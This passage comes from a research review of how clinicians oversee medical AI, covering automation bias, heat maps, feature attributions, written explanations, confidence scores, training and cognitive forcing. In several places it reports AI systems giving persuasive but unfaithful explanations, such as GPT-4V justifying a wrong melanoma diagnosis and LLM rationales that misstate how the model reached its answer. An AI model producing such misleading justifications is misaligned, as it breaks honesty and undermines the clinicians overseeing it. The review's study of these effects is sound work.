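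Clinicians still followed some of the system's least reliable advice. Across the range of outputs labelled 25% confident, they were less accurate with AI than without it. The label was based on earlier tests, in which about three in four diagnoses in that range were wrong. The study had no group without warnings, so the warnings may have prevented some errors, but they did not prevent all of them.

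When the researchers later interviewed 20 of the clinicians, all of them denied that the AI had misled them, although they knew it could be wrong. One said that its mistakes were obvious. People can know about automation bias and still not recognise it in themselves, which is a problem for any hospital that relies on its staff to report it. An individual clinician cannot know what they would have decided without the AI's advice.

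Warnings can work in simpler settings. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition* (2026) describes an experiment in which 175 university students classified tissue samples for an invented disease with help from a biased AI. A warning about the risk of error made them less likely to adopt the AI's bias. The students had no medical knowledge and no workload to manage, so the experiment does not show that a warning would help clinicians on a ward. Longer training does not guarantee protection either, since Sánchez reports that wrong advice misled even physicians trained in AI literacy. Explanations may make matters worse. Applied Radiology's *Study Says Incorrect AI Advice Influences Diagnostic Decisions* describes a study in which explanations that pointed to part of the image led physicians to trust the AI faster, whether or not it was right.

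A provider could withhold doubtful advice instead of asking clinicians to resist it. The knee researchers estimated that hiding the AI's diagnosis on the 16 riskiest of the 200 scans would have prevented 41.7% of the cases in which it misled a clinician, but also 3.2% of those in which it corrected one. Brown, Wrenn and colleagues (2026) studied a similar approach in *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions*, partly because a model's predictions may be less accurate for some groups of patients. The knee estimate assumes that clinicians who see no advice would judge as they did in the unaided round. In a hospital where the AI usually gives advice, they might instead take the absence of advice to mean that nothing is wrong, and make an error of omission.

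## What explanations let a clinician understand

Developers often add explanations to opaque models so that clinicians can check more than the output. The AI Act encourages this by requiring that overseers be able to interpret the output correctly with the tools available. Most of these tools give post-hoc explanations, which are produced after the output and may not reflect how the model reached it. Whether these explanations help depends on what the clinician needs to understand.

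### Computation, reliability and fit

Understanding an output can mean knowing how the model computed it. If a score adds points for age, temperature and blood pressure, the clinician can redo the sum. It can also mean knowing where the model is reliable and where it fails, for instance that a sepsis score runs too high in patients on dialysis. Or it can mean being able to judge whether the output fits the patient. For example, the clinician might know that the fever behind a high score began during a blood transfusion.

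A clinician can have any one of these without the others. A radiologist can know how often the stroke software misses an infarct, and can compare a flag with the scan, without knowing how the network computed the flag. *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (Gitau, 2026) makes a similar distinction for software that classifies bone marrow cells. A pathologist may know which features the model used without knowing how far to trust its answer. Gitau adds that experienced haematologists disagree about borderline cells. Since a diagnosis of myeloma requires that at least 10% of the cells be of one type, pathologists can lack a firm standard even for judging whether the model's answer fits the sample.

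Even the makers of an opaque model may not know how it computed an output. Jack Lindsey of the AI company Anthropic wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proven difficult. A provider can still learn where an opaque model is reliable by testing it on enough kinds of patients. A clinician's ability to judge whether an output fits a patient depends less on the model's opacity than on whether the output is a finding on an image or a risk score.

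| Legal phrase | Understanding it plausibly needs | Can users of an opaque model have it? |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act: understand the system's capacities and limitations | Where the model is reliable | Yes, if the provider has tested it widely |
| AI Act: correctly interpret the output | What the output means and where it is reliable | Yes, unless the phrase also covers how the model computed it |
| AI Act: disregard the output in a particular situation | Whether the output fits the patient | Often for images, less often for risk scores |
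| Cures Act: independently review the basis for a recommendation | The reasons for this particular recommendation | Only if the clinician can find sufficient medical reasons elsewhere |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act: explain the main criteria behind a result | Roughly how the model computed it | Only through an approximate explanation |

The phrase "correctly interpret" is the least clear. Because the Act requires explanatory features only "where applicable", the phrase more plausibly means that overseers must know what an output means and how far they can rely on it, not how the model computed it. The American phrase comes closer to requiring reasons. When software applies a published guideline, a physician can read the guideline and check the patient's details against it, but an opaque model provides no such basis to check.

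### What heat maps, attributions and written reasons show

Heat maps are the most common explanations for medical images. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations. Grad-CAM, a heat-map method, accounted for 20 of the 101 uses of explanation methods in those studies.

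Grad-CAM starts from the way a convolutional network processes an image. The network turns the image into a stack of coarse grids, each recording how strongly one learned pattern appears in each part of the image. Grad-CAM takes the last stack and calculates how much the score for the chosen diagnosis would rise if each pattern were slightly stronger. It multiplies each grid by that number, adds the grids together, sets negative values to zero and stretches the result over the image:

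$$M_c = \max\Big(0,\ \sum_k w_{k,c}\,A_k\Big)$$

Here $A_k$ is the grid for pattern $k$, $w_{k,c}$ is the weight of that pattern for diagnosis $c$, and $M_c$ is the map. Hot areas are where the patterns raised the score. The map doesn't show what the patterns are. It also leaves out evidence that lowered the score and anything the network should have used but ignored.

For risk scores, software can instead give each input a number, called a feature attribution. One popular method, SHAP, borrows a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players. Suppose a sepsis score is 5% for a typical patient, 15% if only the lactate level in the blood is high, 10% if only the heart rate is high, and 40% if both are. Adding lactate first raises the score by 10 points, and adding it second raises the score by 30. SHAP averages the two and credits lactate with 20 points. Heart rate gets the average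 of 5 and 25, which is 15. The two credits add up to the full 35-point rise from 5% to 40%.

The physician sees "lactate +20, heart rate +15". These numbers don't show that lactate alone would have added only 10 points, but they can still be useful. A physician who knows that the patient has just had a seizure, which also raises lactate, can see that the score relies on a misleading value. A colleague who doesn't know about the seizure sees a classic sign of sepsis at the top of the list and has one more reason to believe a score that is wrong.

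Some tools explain a diagnosis by showing similar past cases. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested a version that retrieved only images with the same label as its prediction. If it mistook a harmless mole for melanoma, the user saw only melanomas, even though some harmless moles might have looked just as similar.

Xu and colleagues also tested written explanations. One model made the diagnosis, and GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that can read images, then wrote a justification for it. In one case, the first model labelled a harmless but irregular mole as melanoma, and GPT-4V's explanation included the sentence "The shape of one half does not match the other half". Asymmetry is a recognised warning sign of melanoma, but harmless irregular moles often have it too. GPT-4V had to justify the first model's diagnosis, so it matched the mole's features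 to the signs of melanoma.

A rationale can also mislead when the same model writes both the reasons and the diagnosis. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that such explanations can misrepresent how the model reached its decision. In the paper's own experiment, GPT-4 sometimes reached the right diagnosis but gave a wrong explanation.

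### The right region with the wrong diagnosis

A heat map can be accurate and still support an error. In a simplified example, a patient's right lower lung has collapsed because a tumour is blocking the airway. The X-ray shows a white area low in the right lung, with the heart and windpipe pulled towards it. Pneumonia can produce the same white area but usually leaves the neighbouring structures in place.

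Suppose the network's last layer has two relevant patterns, "white area" and "displaced structures". The score for pneumonia is three times the strength of the white area. The score for collapse is twice the strength of the white area plus twice the strength of the displacement. The white area has a strength of 1.0. The displacement would also reach 1.0 on a good film, but the patient was slightly rotated, so it reaches only 0.3. Pneumonia scores 3.0 and collapse 2.6, so the software reports pneumonia. On a good film, collapse would have scored 4.0 against 3.0 for pneumonia, and the software would have reported collapse.

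The heat map for pneumonia has a value of 3.0 over the right lower lung and zero elsewhere. The radiologist isn't shown the map for collapse, which would also be highest over the right lower lung, at 2.0, with 0.6 beside the heart. The radiologist would have pointed to the right lower lung too, so the pneumonia map seems to confirm that the software detected what a radiologist sees.

The mistake arose beside the heart, where the pneumonia map has no colour. A radiologist can catch it by looking for displaced structures and using medical knowledge to judge whether pneumonia fits the image. Nothing on the map indicates that this check is needed, and the coloured areas may draw attention away from the heart. If nobody notices the mistake, the patient will be given antibiotics while the tumour grows.

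### Heat maps from deliberately biased models

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested an easier case, in which the heat map pointed to the wrong place. They recruited 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Participants read short descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays and laboratory results, and estimated how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease each was to be a cause.

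Each participant judged two cases alone and six with AI predictions. For three of the six, the predictions came from a model the researchers had deliberately biased, such as one that gave a high probability of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over. About half the participants also saw heat maps. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the maps for biased models highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density, which is a sign of age.

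Participants were right 73.0% of the time without AI. The ordinary model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points without heat maps and by 4.4 points with them. The biased models lowered it by 11.3 points without heat maps and by 9.1 with them. The heat maps recovered about 2.3 points of the lost accuracy (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2), which is compatible with no benefit but also with recovering more than half of the loss.

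*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026), which argues for verifying outputs instead of explaining them, cites the 9.1-point loss in a passage on the harm that explanations can do. The loss was larger without explanations, so the experiment is not evidence of that harm. It does show that a visible clue is of little help to people who don't know how to read it. Jabbour told the university that clinicians have to understand both the explanation and what it communicates. The participants were not radiologists, who might have wondered why a pneumonia model was relying on bone. But radiologists would face the harder problem in the lung example, where the coloured area is the right one.

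### Better on average, worse on the errors

Explanations did clearer harm in an experiment in which 257 medical students made 3,855 diagnostic decisions and were paid according to their accuracy. Khanna, Wang and colleagues found in *AI Transparency Paradox* that explanations raised accuracy by 4.3 percentage points when the AI was right and lowered it by 4.6 points when the AI was wrong.

On those figures, explanations raise overall accuracy whenever the AI errs in fewer than about 48% of cases. If it errs in 5%, the students gain 4.3 points on 95% of cases and lose 4.6 on the rest, a net gain of nearly 3.9 points. A hospital that measured only overall accuracy would see an improvement and miss that its overseers had become worse at handling the wrong outputs that oversight is meant to catch.

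The dermatology study by Xu and colleagues found a similar trade-off in people with no medical training. *Nature Medicine* published it on 4 August 2026, according to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*. Each of the 623 participants judged whether the moles in 12 photographs were harmless or melanomas, with and without an AI that was right on 10 of them. The researchers randomly assigned participants to see a prediction with a confidence figure, or the same prediction with a heat map, similar images or a written explanation.

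Written explanations changed accuracy the most, raising it by 13.4 points when the AI was right (compared with 8.6 for the prediction alone) and lowering it by 21.1 points when the AI was wrong (compared with 14.6). The effects of heat maps and similar images fell between those of written explanations and the prediction alone. Because the AI was right five times out of six, written explanations still gave the largest overall gain, 7.7 points. Zewe reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that lay participants found vague or generic explanations more convincing.

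In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations likewise increased the share of correct advice that participants followed, from 69.9% to 74.6%. Participants overrode about the same share of wrong advice with explanations (37.7%) as without them (40.0%). The table shows the percentage-point changes from adding an explanation in each experiment.

| Experiment | Explanation added | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong or biased |
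|---|---|---|---|
| Jabbour and colleagues, hospital clinicians | Heat map | +1.5 | +2.3, not significant |
| Khanna and colleagues, medical students | Explanation of the advice | +4.3 | −4.6 |
| Xu and colleagues, lay people | Written reasons | +4.8 | −6.5 |
| *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* | Written reasons | +4.7 | −2.3, not significant |

In every row, people did better with an explanation when the advice was correct, but no experiment found a significant benefit when the advice was wrong. If explanations let people tell good advice from bad, both columns should show gains.

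### How much clinical training protects

Wrong explanations did much less damage to the accuracy of the 153 primary care physicians in the study by Xu and colleagues. These physicians had the harder task of typing up to three possible diagnoses for each of 12 photographs of skin conditions. The AI raised the share of cases in which their first diagnosis was correct by 21.5 percentage points, and its errors hardly lowered their accuracy, whatever kind of explanation they saw. Xu told Columbia that experts can test an explanation against what they already know, but less experienced users may treat it as part of the evidence.

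That account is plausible, but the physicians' accuracy had little room to fall. Without assistance, their first diagnosis was correct in only 11.5% of cases, while the lay participants started at about 70% on their yes-or-no question. Even if wrong advice had overturned every diagnosis the physicians would have got right, their average accuracy would have fallen by only about 11 percentage points.

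The comparison with 320 medical students is fairer, because they did the same task as the physicians. Xu and colleagues counted participants as "deferential" if they were right only on images that the AI also got right. After adjustment, the share of deferential participants was about 7 percentage points higher among students than among physicians. The measure partly reflects knowledge, though, because a student who ignored the AI's wrong answer and gave a different wrong answer would still count as deferential. The study therefore supports the claim that training protects people from persuasive errors, but it doesn't show how strong the protection is.

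The physicians' accuracy also improved least with written explanations, which raised it by 17.7 points, about 8 fewer than the prediction alone, though this difference was not statistically significant. Their confidence, however, matched their accuracy better with written explanations than without AI.

The protection may also weaken when physicians see the explanation before giving their own answer. Among physicians who saw the AI's answer first, written explanations produced the largest rise in deference, 19 points. Xu and colleagues wrote in the preprint that seeing the AI first led to worse outcomes when it was wrong. In the published abstract, reproduced in Stanford University's *All Publications*, they write only that it "may lead to stronger anchoring bias".

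### Step-by-step reasoning and lists of diagnoses

Spitzer and colleagues report the most favourable recent result for written reasons. They asked 101 US radiologists to diagnose 20 published cases, each with a short description and at least one scan. One group worked alone. The other three groups saw advice from GPT-4, which was either a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five diagnoses with short justifications, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. The group that saw step-by-step reasoning was 12.2 percentage points more accurate than the unaided group and 7.2 points more accurate than the single-diagnosis group.

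Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helped radiologists find and correct the model's errors, but their figures support this only in comparison with the list. When the model was wrong, radiologists gave the same diagnosis as the model in 30.4% of cases after reading the reasoning, and in between 63% and 80% with the list. Without an explanation, they did so in 25.0% to 30.6% of cases, depending on whether the brief accompanying text was correct.

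Much of the advantage of step-by-step reasoning seems to have come from better advice. GPT-4 was right in 80% of the cases when it reasoned step by step and in 75% when it gave a single diagnosis. Among cases where the advice was equally right or wrong in every format, the benefit of step-by-step reasoning was no longer significant, although this restriction also removed the cases where the format made the most difference. The quality of the reasoning mattered little. When the diagnosis was correct, radiologists followed it 90.8% of the time if the reasoning was sound and 94.0% of the time if it was flawed. If they had been checking the reasoning closely, they should have followed the diagnosis less often when the reasoning was flawed.

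The result for lists conflicts with the FDA's 2022 view that single answers carry the greater risk of automation bias. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five options can falsely seem complete, so that a radiologist doesn't consider a sixth. The comparison is not quite fair, because the model made more errors in the list format, and radiologists might have made some of the same mistakes unaided. The result is still a reason to test lists before treating them as a safeguard.

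### Clinicians' preferences and their ability to catch errors

*A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis* (Wagner and Schlippe, 2026) surveyed 33 people, mostly physicians, and 88% agreed that it is important for an AI to explain its diagnosis. Participants preferred a box around the abnormal area combined with a written report. They found heat maps harder to understand than no explanation.

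Each participant also judged one correct and one incorrect diagnosis for each method. Across all methods, half trusted the false diagnoses. Even with the preferred combination, 32% of the participants' diagnoses were false and another 20% partly false. Because each method was tested on very few images, these figures are better evidence that people can like an explanation and still be wrong than of which method is safest.

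The review by Ud Din and colleagues found the same gap across the field. Of 33 studies that measured whether clinicians understood the explanations, 25 reported a benefit, and 24 of 33 reported greater trust or confidence. Only six studies explicitly tested whether explanations stopped clinicians from accepting wrong predictions. Two found a benefit, one had mixed results, one found no effect and two found harm. In one of the studies that found harm, clinicians accepted 86% of the predictions that the researchers knew to be wrong. Both studies that found a benefit used designs meant to make clinicians stop and think, including one that presented opposing arguments.

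Three of the more rigorous studies in the review suggest that ordinary heat maps add little:

- 35 neurosurgeons reading brain scans improved from 82.5% to 87.7% with AI predictions and to 88.5% when heat maps accompanied them, a further gain that was not significant.
- 45 emergency physicians who received predictions and heat maps while treating real patients did not change their diagnoses.
- 27 ophthalmologists often overestimated how well they understood the explanations they saw.

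Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025), however, found in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* that 76 dermatologists diagnosed melanoma more accurately when the AI gave reasons resembling a dermatologist's than when it gave only a prediction. An earlier study of the same approach, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2023), found greater trust and confidence but no significant gain in accuracy. Overall accuracy can rise because doctors accept more correct advice, as the medical students did, so these results don't show whether the reasons helped anyone reject a wrong diagnosis from the AI.

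*The Effect of AI Explanations on Medical Experts Detecting Misdiagnosis* (Aslan, 2024) reports an online experiment in which 202 medical experts dealt with an AI that had made a misdiagnosis. Of the explanations compared, feature attributions worked best for detecting the error. The result is preliminary, and the ranking does not show how many misdiagnoses the experts missed even with feature attributions.

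Combining explanation formats may help. In *Fool Me Once?* (2024), text explanations led users to rely too much on the AI, and adding a heat map reduced the problem. This may be because readers can compare the two and notice errors, such as when the text describes a shadow in the left lung but the map colours the right.

### Interpretable models, validated black boxes and accountability

Scholars who agree that post-hoc explanations are unreliable draw different conclusions. Rudin would replace opaque models with interpretable ones wherever possible. Rudin argues that a post-hoc explanation that matched the model in every case would be the model itself, so any simpler explanation must sometimes be wrong, and the user cannot tell when. An interpretable model avoids this problem because its own calculation is the explanation.

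*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana et al., 2015) describes a model that had learned that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. Patients with asthma did die less often in the hospital data, because doctors gave them more intensive care. The researchers could see the faulty rule and remove it. Doctors relying on an opaque network trained on the same data might have sent patients with asthma home.

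But the developers who found that fault had time to study the whole model, and a clinician handling one case may benefit less. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2021), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, asked lay people to predict apartment prices with the help of a simple formula. Those who could see how the formula worked were worse at correcting its large mistakes than those who couldn't, perhaps because the extra detail distracted them. Predicting apartment prices is very different from practicing medicine, but the result shows that people can know how a model computed an output and still not notice that the output is absurd.

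In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, London (2019) defends opaque models that have passed strict tests. London compares them to drugs that nobody fully understands, points to medicine's long record of plausible theories that turned out to be wrong, and concludes that doctors should care more about proven accuracy than about explanations. In *Who Is Afraid of Black Box Algorithms?*, Durán and Jongsma (2021) argue that users can have good grounds to trust an opaque model if it has passed suitable tests, holds up under changed conditions and has a good track record. They add that these grounds alone do not justify a physician in acting on an output.

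Under their position, clinicians know where a model is reliable, as the AI Act's phrase about capacities and limitations requires. They are right not to treat a good track record as permission to stop assessing the patient, since it doesn't show which individual outputs are wrong.

In *The False Hope of Current Approaches to Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Health Care*, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) also favour rigorous validation, but go further by warning clinicians against explanations of individual outputs. They accept that developers can use explanations to look for faults in a model. In *Beware Explanations from AI in Health Care*, Babic, Gerke and colleagues (2021) object that post-hoc explanations give reasons that may have no causal connection to the prediction, so users gain a false impression of understanding.

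Holm replies that an explanation need not be exact. The ideal gas law treats molecules as points that do not attract one another. This is false, but the law still helps people understand why a heated gas presses harder on its container. A simplified account of an AI model could be just as useful. However, physicists know that the gas law breaks down at high pressure and low temperature, while radiologists have no comparable way to tell when a heat map is misleading. Holm accepts that explanation methods still have to meet the standard that scientists set for their idealised models.

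Lawyers and ethicists who insist on explanations often care more about answering for decisions than about catching errors. Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues (2017), in *Accountability of AI Under the Law*, argue that the law usually requires an explanation to give the main factors in a decision and whether changing one of them would have changed the result, but not every step of the calculation. Software can test the effect of such a change even in an opaque model, by altering an input and running the model again. *Beyond the algorithm*, a review of ethics in radiology and cancer care, describes Ahmed's argument that opaque models threaten clinicians' ability to judge reliability, most of all where second opinions are scarce. Holm emphasises that clinicians choose which evidence to present to a patient and must be able to justify it.

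The demand for reasons is strong, but a persuasive false reason can make accountability worse. A patient may agree to surgery because of a rationale that had nothing to do with the model's prediction, and a court may take that rationale as proof that the doctor checked the prediction. Doctors can often avoid this by giving their own reasons. A radiologist who disagrees with a pneumonia label can point to a displaced heart, and one who agrees with a stroke flag can point to the infarct, without knowing how either model works. But a physician who withholds a treatment because of a risk score alone has no such evidence.

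## Matching trust to the model's reliability

Article 14(4)(d) of the AI Act requires that overseers be able to disregard or override an output. That ability protects patients only if clinicians rely on the model when it is right and disregard it when it is wrong. Explanations mostly help people accept good advice and do little to help them reject bad advice. Researchers have therefore also tested training, confidence scores, cognitive forcing and feedback on outcomes.

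### Measuring reliance on right and wrong advice

A clinician's stated trust in a model is a poor guide to how well they use it, as Raees and Papangelis (2026) argue in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments. A person may distrust a system but have to use it anyway, or trust one mainly because it tends to agree with them. Choudhury and colleagues' participants, for example, trusted wrong recommendations less than correct ones but often accepted the wrong ones anyway.

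An agreement rate measures behaviour, but it can hide large differences between clinicians. Suppose two clinicians review the same 100 yes-or-no outputs from a model that is right on 80 of them, and each agrees with 80.

| | Clinician A | Clinician B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct outputs accepted | 76 of 80 | 60 of 80 |
| Wrong outputs accepted | 4 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Overall agreement | 80% | 80% |
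| Catch rate | 80% | 0% |
| Wrongful override rate | 5% | 25% |
| Final errors | 8 | 40 |

Clinician A cuts the model's 20 errors to 8, while Clinician B doubles them to 40. A hospital that logged only how often clinicians agreed with the model would rate both equally. Clinician B relies on the model more when it is wrong than when it is right, which could happen if its mistakes look more plausible to a physician than its less obvious correct answers.

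The catch rate and the wrongful override rate distinguish these clinicians, but don't show whether the advice changed anyone's mind. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) uses two measures that do, if people record an answer before they see the advice. Relative AI reliance (RAIR) covers cases where the person is initially wrong and the model is right, and relative self-reliance (RSR) covers the reverse.

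$$\text{RAIR} = \frac{\text{switches to the correct advice}}{\text{wrong first answers followed by correct advice}}$$

$$\text{RSR} = \frac{\text{correct first answers kept}}{\text{correct first answers followed by wrong advice}}$$

A clinician who always adopts the model's answer has a RAIR of 100% and an RSR of 0%, and one who never does has the reverse. The dermatologists studied by Küper and colleagues had a RAIR of about 10% and an RSR of about 86%, so their main problem was rejecting good advice. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes a cruder measure, the "switch fraction", which counts how often people change their answer to match the AI's. The switch fraction would have shown that the dermatologists rarely switched, but not that switching more often would have helped them.

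RAIR and RSR leave out cases where the clinician and the model start with the same wrong answer. Such cases were common in the Spanish primary care trial, so a hospital also needs the overall catch rate.

Published figures also depend on what the researchers counted as reliance. *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (2026) reports over-reliance of 23.9% and aversion to correct answers of 4.6% for one system. But the study counted physicians as trusting an answer if they ranked it first, even though they might not be willing to act on it.

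In 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, the participants were novices rather than professionals. In *Over-Relying on Reliance*, Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues (2025) argue that measures of trust and reliance can also miss ways in which clinicians successfully use AI. For example, a physician who doubts a sepsis alert might order a lactate test and decide based on the result. That may be the best response available, but it is neither accepting nor rejecting the alert.

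### Training

The AI Act relies heavily on training, both in its literacy duty and its requirement for competent overseers. Qazi and colleagues ran a trial to test whether trained physicians can resist wrong AI advice (*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, preprint 2025, published in *NEJM AI* 2026). The 44 participants, all physicians in Pakistan, had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically.

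Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o. About 70% consulted them, according to NEJM Clinician. The researchers randomly assigned half the physicians to receive unmodified recommendations and half to receive recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

Physicians given clean advice averaged 84.9% on a score that covered their diagnoses, evidence and proposed next steps, while those given flawed advice averaged 73.3%. The adjusted difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The first-choice diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases with clean advice and 76.1% with flawed advice.

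Only three of the six cases contained errors, so if the other three were unaffected, the loss on the cases with errors averaged about 28 points. Some of that loss reflects the lack of correct recommendations, which the comparison group received for the same cases. The trial therefore did not measure how the physicians would have done without AI.

The trial also had no untrained group, as Sánchez points out. It shows that trained physicians remain vulnerable, but not that their training was useless. Untrained physicians might have lost the same 14 points, or 25.

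In a reply, Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu argued that wrong information misleads physicians whatever its source. Sánchez cites a supporting experiment in which the same incorrect advice reduced physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether researchers attributed it to an AI system or to a human expert. If the reply is right, "automation bias" is a misleading name for what the trial measured, and practice in checking any second opinion might help more than a course about language models.

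The objection matters less for oversight than for psychology. A hospital that appoints a physician to catch a model's errors needs to know how many the physician catches, even if a mistaken colleague would have been just as persuasive. A model can also make the same mistake in every hospital that uses it, while a colleague's mistake usually affects only a few patients.

### Confidence scores

A provider can display a score for the model's confidence in each output. The score is calibrated if it matches how often the model is right, so that about 80 of every 100 outputs labelled "80% confident" are correct.

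Suppose a model labels 800 of 1,000 outputs 98% confident and the other 200 outputs 80% confident. If these labels are calibrated, 16 of the 800 outputs and 40 of the 200 are wrong. An overseer with time to check only 200 outputs closely could check the less confident ones, which include 40 of the 56 errors. Checking 200 outputs at random would cover only about 11 errors.

A useful score must be calibrated, and it must also differ between outputs that are likely to be right and outputs that are likely to be wrong. If the same model labeled all 1,000 outputs 94.4% confident, the score would be perfectly calibrated, since 56 of them are wrong, but it would not help the overseer decide which ones to check.

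Scores can lose their calibration when a hospital's patients differ from those in the training data. Suppose 20% of patients at the hospital that supplied the data have a disease, and half of those with a score of 50% turn out to have it. At a clinic where only 5% of patients have the disease, a patient with the same findings is less likely to have it. The odds of disease before any findings are 0.25 at the hospital and about 0.053 at the clinic, so the 1 to 1 odds implied by a score of 50% become 0.053 divided by 0.25, or about 0.21, for the clinic patient. The screen still shows 50%, but the true probability is about 17%.

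This correction assumes that the disease looks the same in both places. It also requires someone to know how common the disease is at the clinic.

A score can also be calibrated overall but wrong for a particular group. Suppose a model shows a 20% risk of sepsis for each of 1,000 patients, and 200 of them develop it. If 100 of the patients are on dialysis and only 5 of those develop sepsis, the true risk is 5% for dialysis patients and about 22% for everyone else. A physician treating a dialysis patient would see four times the true risk, even though the provider could truthfully report that the score was calibrated.

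A model's confidence score may be almost meaningless for a very unusual patient. A network that can output only "pneumonia" or "heart failure" has to divide 100% between them, even if the patient has a tumour. It may assign 95% to pneumonia because the scan looks less like heart failure. The score may therefore fail to warn the overseer when a warning is most needed.

Even an informative score helps only if clinicians act on it. In the knee MRI study, clinicians followed some bad advice despite a coloured bar that showed low confidence. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) had better results in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. They gave 72 physicians with AI training six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The advice again contained planted errors in half the cases. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for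 each case, an accuracy rating with a coloured traffic light. The ratings were averages from three language models of different families.

The group with these signals scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). This gain is about half the size of the loss in the first trial, though the two trials used different versions of ChatGPT. The physicians saw the benchmark figure and the traffic light together, so their separate effects are unknown. It is also unclear from the higher average whether physicians rejected more correct advice.

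Planted errors may have made the traffic light look more effective than it would be in practice. Other language models have a good chance of detecting an error that researchers insert into ChatGPT's advice, but when ChatGPT makes a mistake itself, models trained on similar text may make the same mistake and show a green light.

### Cognitive forcing

Cognitive forcing makes clinicians commit to their own judgement before they see the model's output. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) uses the term more broadly, to include checklists and "diagnostic time-outs", and traces the idea to medicine and aviation. It describes an experiment in which people relied less on an AI's bad suggestions when they had to consider why the AI might be wrong.

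According to *AI Watchdog* (2026), forcing people to stop and think reduces automation bias in one-off decisions more reliably than giving them explanations does. The two stop-and-think designs that helped in Ud Din and colleagues' review are consistent with this finding.

The evidence from clinical tasks is mixed. *AI Watchdog* cites a study with 373 participants in which three forms of forcing failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations about psychiatric patients' risk of violence, particularly among people with a low "need for cognition", who take less pleasure in effortful thinking. In the heart-sound experiment, committing to an answer first had no overall benefit.

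These failures are understandable, because having their own answer doesn't help clinicians much in choosing between it and the model's. A psychiatrist who judges a patient's risk to be low and then sees "high" on the screen still has to decide which to believe. If the patient stays in hospital, the psychiatrist may never find out which judgment was right. Forcing should work better where a clinician can look again at the evidence, such as an image, and where the main danger is accepting the output without thinking.

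Clinicians who have committed to an answer may also defend it too firmly. The dermatologists with a RAIR of 10% had all recorded their own rating before seeing the advice, but the study had no comparison group that saw the advice immediately, so it cannot show that the order made them reluctant to change their ratings. For a model that errs in 5% of cases, catching 60% of its errors instead of 40% removes 10 errors per 1,000 cases. If forcing also makes clinicians overturn an extra 1.1% of the correct outputs, it adds about 10 errors and cancels the benefit.

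*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* reports that the forcing functions that reduced over-reliance most were often the ones people found frustrating or cumbersome. On a busy ward, a physician might type the first plausible diagnosis into a required box just to see the model's answer. The hospital would then have a record of an independent judgement that the physician never really made.

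Regardless of these results, forcing has the practical advantage of recording the first answers that a hospital needs to calculate RAIR and RSR. The hospital can then find out whether its own clinicians improve or spoil the model's advice. Whether the human or the model reads first also affects how much time each case takes.

### Learning from outcomes

People calibrate their trust much better when they find out whether the advice was right. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) describes four experiments in which participants answered 30 questions on subjects such as physics, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with an advisor. The advisor was usually a language model that the researchers had told to argue for a particular answer.

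Participants learned to recognise a bad advisor within five conversations, but only when they were told the correct answer after each one. With this feedback, a model with a record of good advice persuaded them 67% of the time and one with a record of bad advice 21% of the time. Without it, the misleading model persuaded them 48% of the time and the helpful one 38%. Reliance tended to start high and fall only when people saw evidence of mistakes.

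The questions were hard (students in a preliminary test got fewer than half right), so participants had little knowledge to help them judge the advice. Physicians would usually know more about their cases. In one experiment, participants followed language models more often than human advisors (83% against 65%), which is some evidence against the view that the source of wrong information makes no difference. However, the human advisors were other participants, and physicians might defer more to a respected colleague.

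Feedback can teach people how often a model is right without teaching them which outputs are wrong. Choudhury and colleagues' participants received feedback after every decision and still accepted half of the wrong recommendations. Jones and colleagues' participants had an easier task. The most misleading model was always wrong, so they only had to learn to ignore it, which an overseer cannot do with a model that is right 95% of the time.

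Even learning a model's average error rate takes many cases. A clinician would need the correct answers for about 150 cases to have an 80% chance of detecting that the error rate is 10% rather than the advertised 5%.

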